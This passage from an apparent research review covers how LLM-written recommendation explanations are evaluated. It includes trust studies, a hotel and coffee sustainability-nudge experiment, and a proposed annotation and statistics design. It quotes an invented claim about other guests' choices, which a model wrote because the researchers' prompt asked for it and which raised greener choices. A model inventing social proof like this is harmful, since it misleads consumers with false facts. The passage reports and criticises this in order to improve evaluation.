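Studies of recommendation explanations have mostly asked people for their impressions. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes several. In one, 94 people assessed film explanations written by ChatGPT, and personalized explanations seemed more effective than generic ones when the recommendation was less relevant. In another, with 97 people, participants trusted explanations from a language model more than those from fixed templates, and were more satisfied with them, because of their fluency and richer context, though a false explanation can have both qualities.

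A third study suggests that honest explanations can reduce trust. Among 341 users of a system that recommended fitness plans, trust in the recommendations fell when explanations revealed that the system had used their friends' social media activity. Those explanations were faithful if the system did work that way. The result fits the earlier finding of Wardatzky and colleagues that readers preferred explanations with invented viewing histories.

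*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) measured both what people chose and what they thought. The 529 participants picked a hotel in Vienna or a brand of instant coffee from four recommendations, all of which matched their stated preferences on the same features. Two of the four had an environmental advantage, such as a Green Key certificate for a hotel or recyclable packaging for a coffee. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each item.

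The explanations came in four versions. The first covered only the person's preferences. The second also named the certificate or packaging in plain words. The third described its benefits, and the fourth claimed that other customers had chosen the item because of it.

| Explanation | Chose a greener item | Change in rated usefulness (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | – |
| Plain mention | 54% | +0.47 |
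| Benefits | 69% | +0.50 |
| Other customers' choices | 67% | +0.40 |

People found all three greener versions more useful for choosing, by almost the same amount. But only two of them affected what people chose; the plain mention had no detectable effect. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone can miss the outcome that matters. This applies to PRAG's evaluation too, since an explanation rated "more informative" may not help anyone choose a hotel.

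They also checked factual support more carefully than most researchers in this field. They used GPT-5.2 to compare every environmental claim with the item's verified certificate or packaging, and it found 99.2% supported. The six unsupported claims were more specific than the verified facts. For example, "recyclable packaging" became a promise that the packaging will be recycled. Two researchers then labelled 59 explanations without knowing GPT-5.2's results, and they agreed with each other on 98.3%.

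This check covered only the environmental attribute, so it could miss other unsupported claims. One printed explanation mentions "complimentary Wi-Fi", but the list of matched features does not specify that the Wi-Fi is free. More seriously, the fourth version states that many guests booking in the area have "chosen this hotel for its Green Key certification". The prompt asked Claude for "a concrete behavioral observation about what similar guests actually did", but the hotel data that Halimeh and colleagues describe consist of facilities, distance from the centre, a picture and any certificates, with no record of what other guests booked or why.

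The claim about other guests therefore appears to be a factual hallucination that the researchers requested in their own prompt. It passed the check because the certificate it mentions is real. Of the people who read such claims, 67% chose a greener item, compared with 54% of those who read the plain mention. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.032), but it is the closest thing in this literature to a measurement of how an unsupported claim affects a reader's choice. These readers were just as satisfied with their choice as the other groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed a problem.

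The evidence that readers would miss a false detail in a recommendation explanation is consistent but indirect, because none of these studies planted one and counted how many readers noticed.

### An adequate test

A better human test would need one group of people to check the explanations and another to read them as customers do.

The same model should generate all the explanations, so that only the evidence differs. Researchers could give a current language model the same guest, hotel and instructions three times: once without reviews, once with retrieved reviews of the hotel, and once with reviews of a different hotel. The last condition would show how much of any gain comes from having the right evidence rather than just having reviews to imitate.

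Checkers would be able to search all of the hotel's reviews, not just those the system retrieved. Otherwise they might mark a claim as unsupported because the retriever missed the review that supports it. The checkers would not know which condition an explanation came from.

Human readers would label individual statements, as the language-model judge does for Kabongo and Guigue's scores. Each statement needs one of three labels (supported, contradicted or not mentioned), because a missing pool is a worse surprise for a guest than an ordinary view. RAGTruth's annotators marked individual words instead of whole statements.

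At least two people should label every statement, and the researchers should report how often they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two checkers choose between two labels, and each labels 70% of statements as supported, they would agree by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.30 / 0.42, or 0.71, which is reasonably good. High agreement means much less when almost every statement is supported. If both checkers accept 98% of statements, they would agree 96% of the time by chance, which is why Halimeh and colleagues reported only raw agreement. Adding statements that the researchers know to be false would solve this problem and also show how many false statements the checkers miss.

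The same sign test can then compare explanations written with and without the right reviews. Suppose 400 recommendations each have one explanation of each kind. In 260 cases the two do equally well, in 90 only the version with reviews is fully supported, and in 50 only the version without is. The version with reviews therefore wins 40 more of the 140 untied comparisons than it loses, which gives a z of 3.4. The test counts whole explanations because several statements in one explanation can share the same mistake and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

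The second group would see only the explanations, some with links to the reviews and some without. After reading one, they would answer questions about the hotel, such as whether the pool is heated, and say how sure they are. They would then choose between that hotel and a similar one. Comparing their answers with the first group's labels would show whether the links reduce the number of false beliefs or only make people more confident in them.
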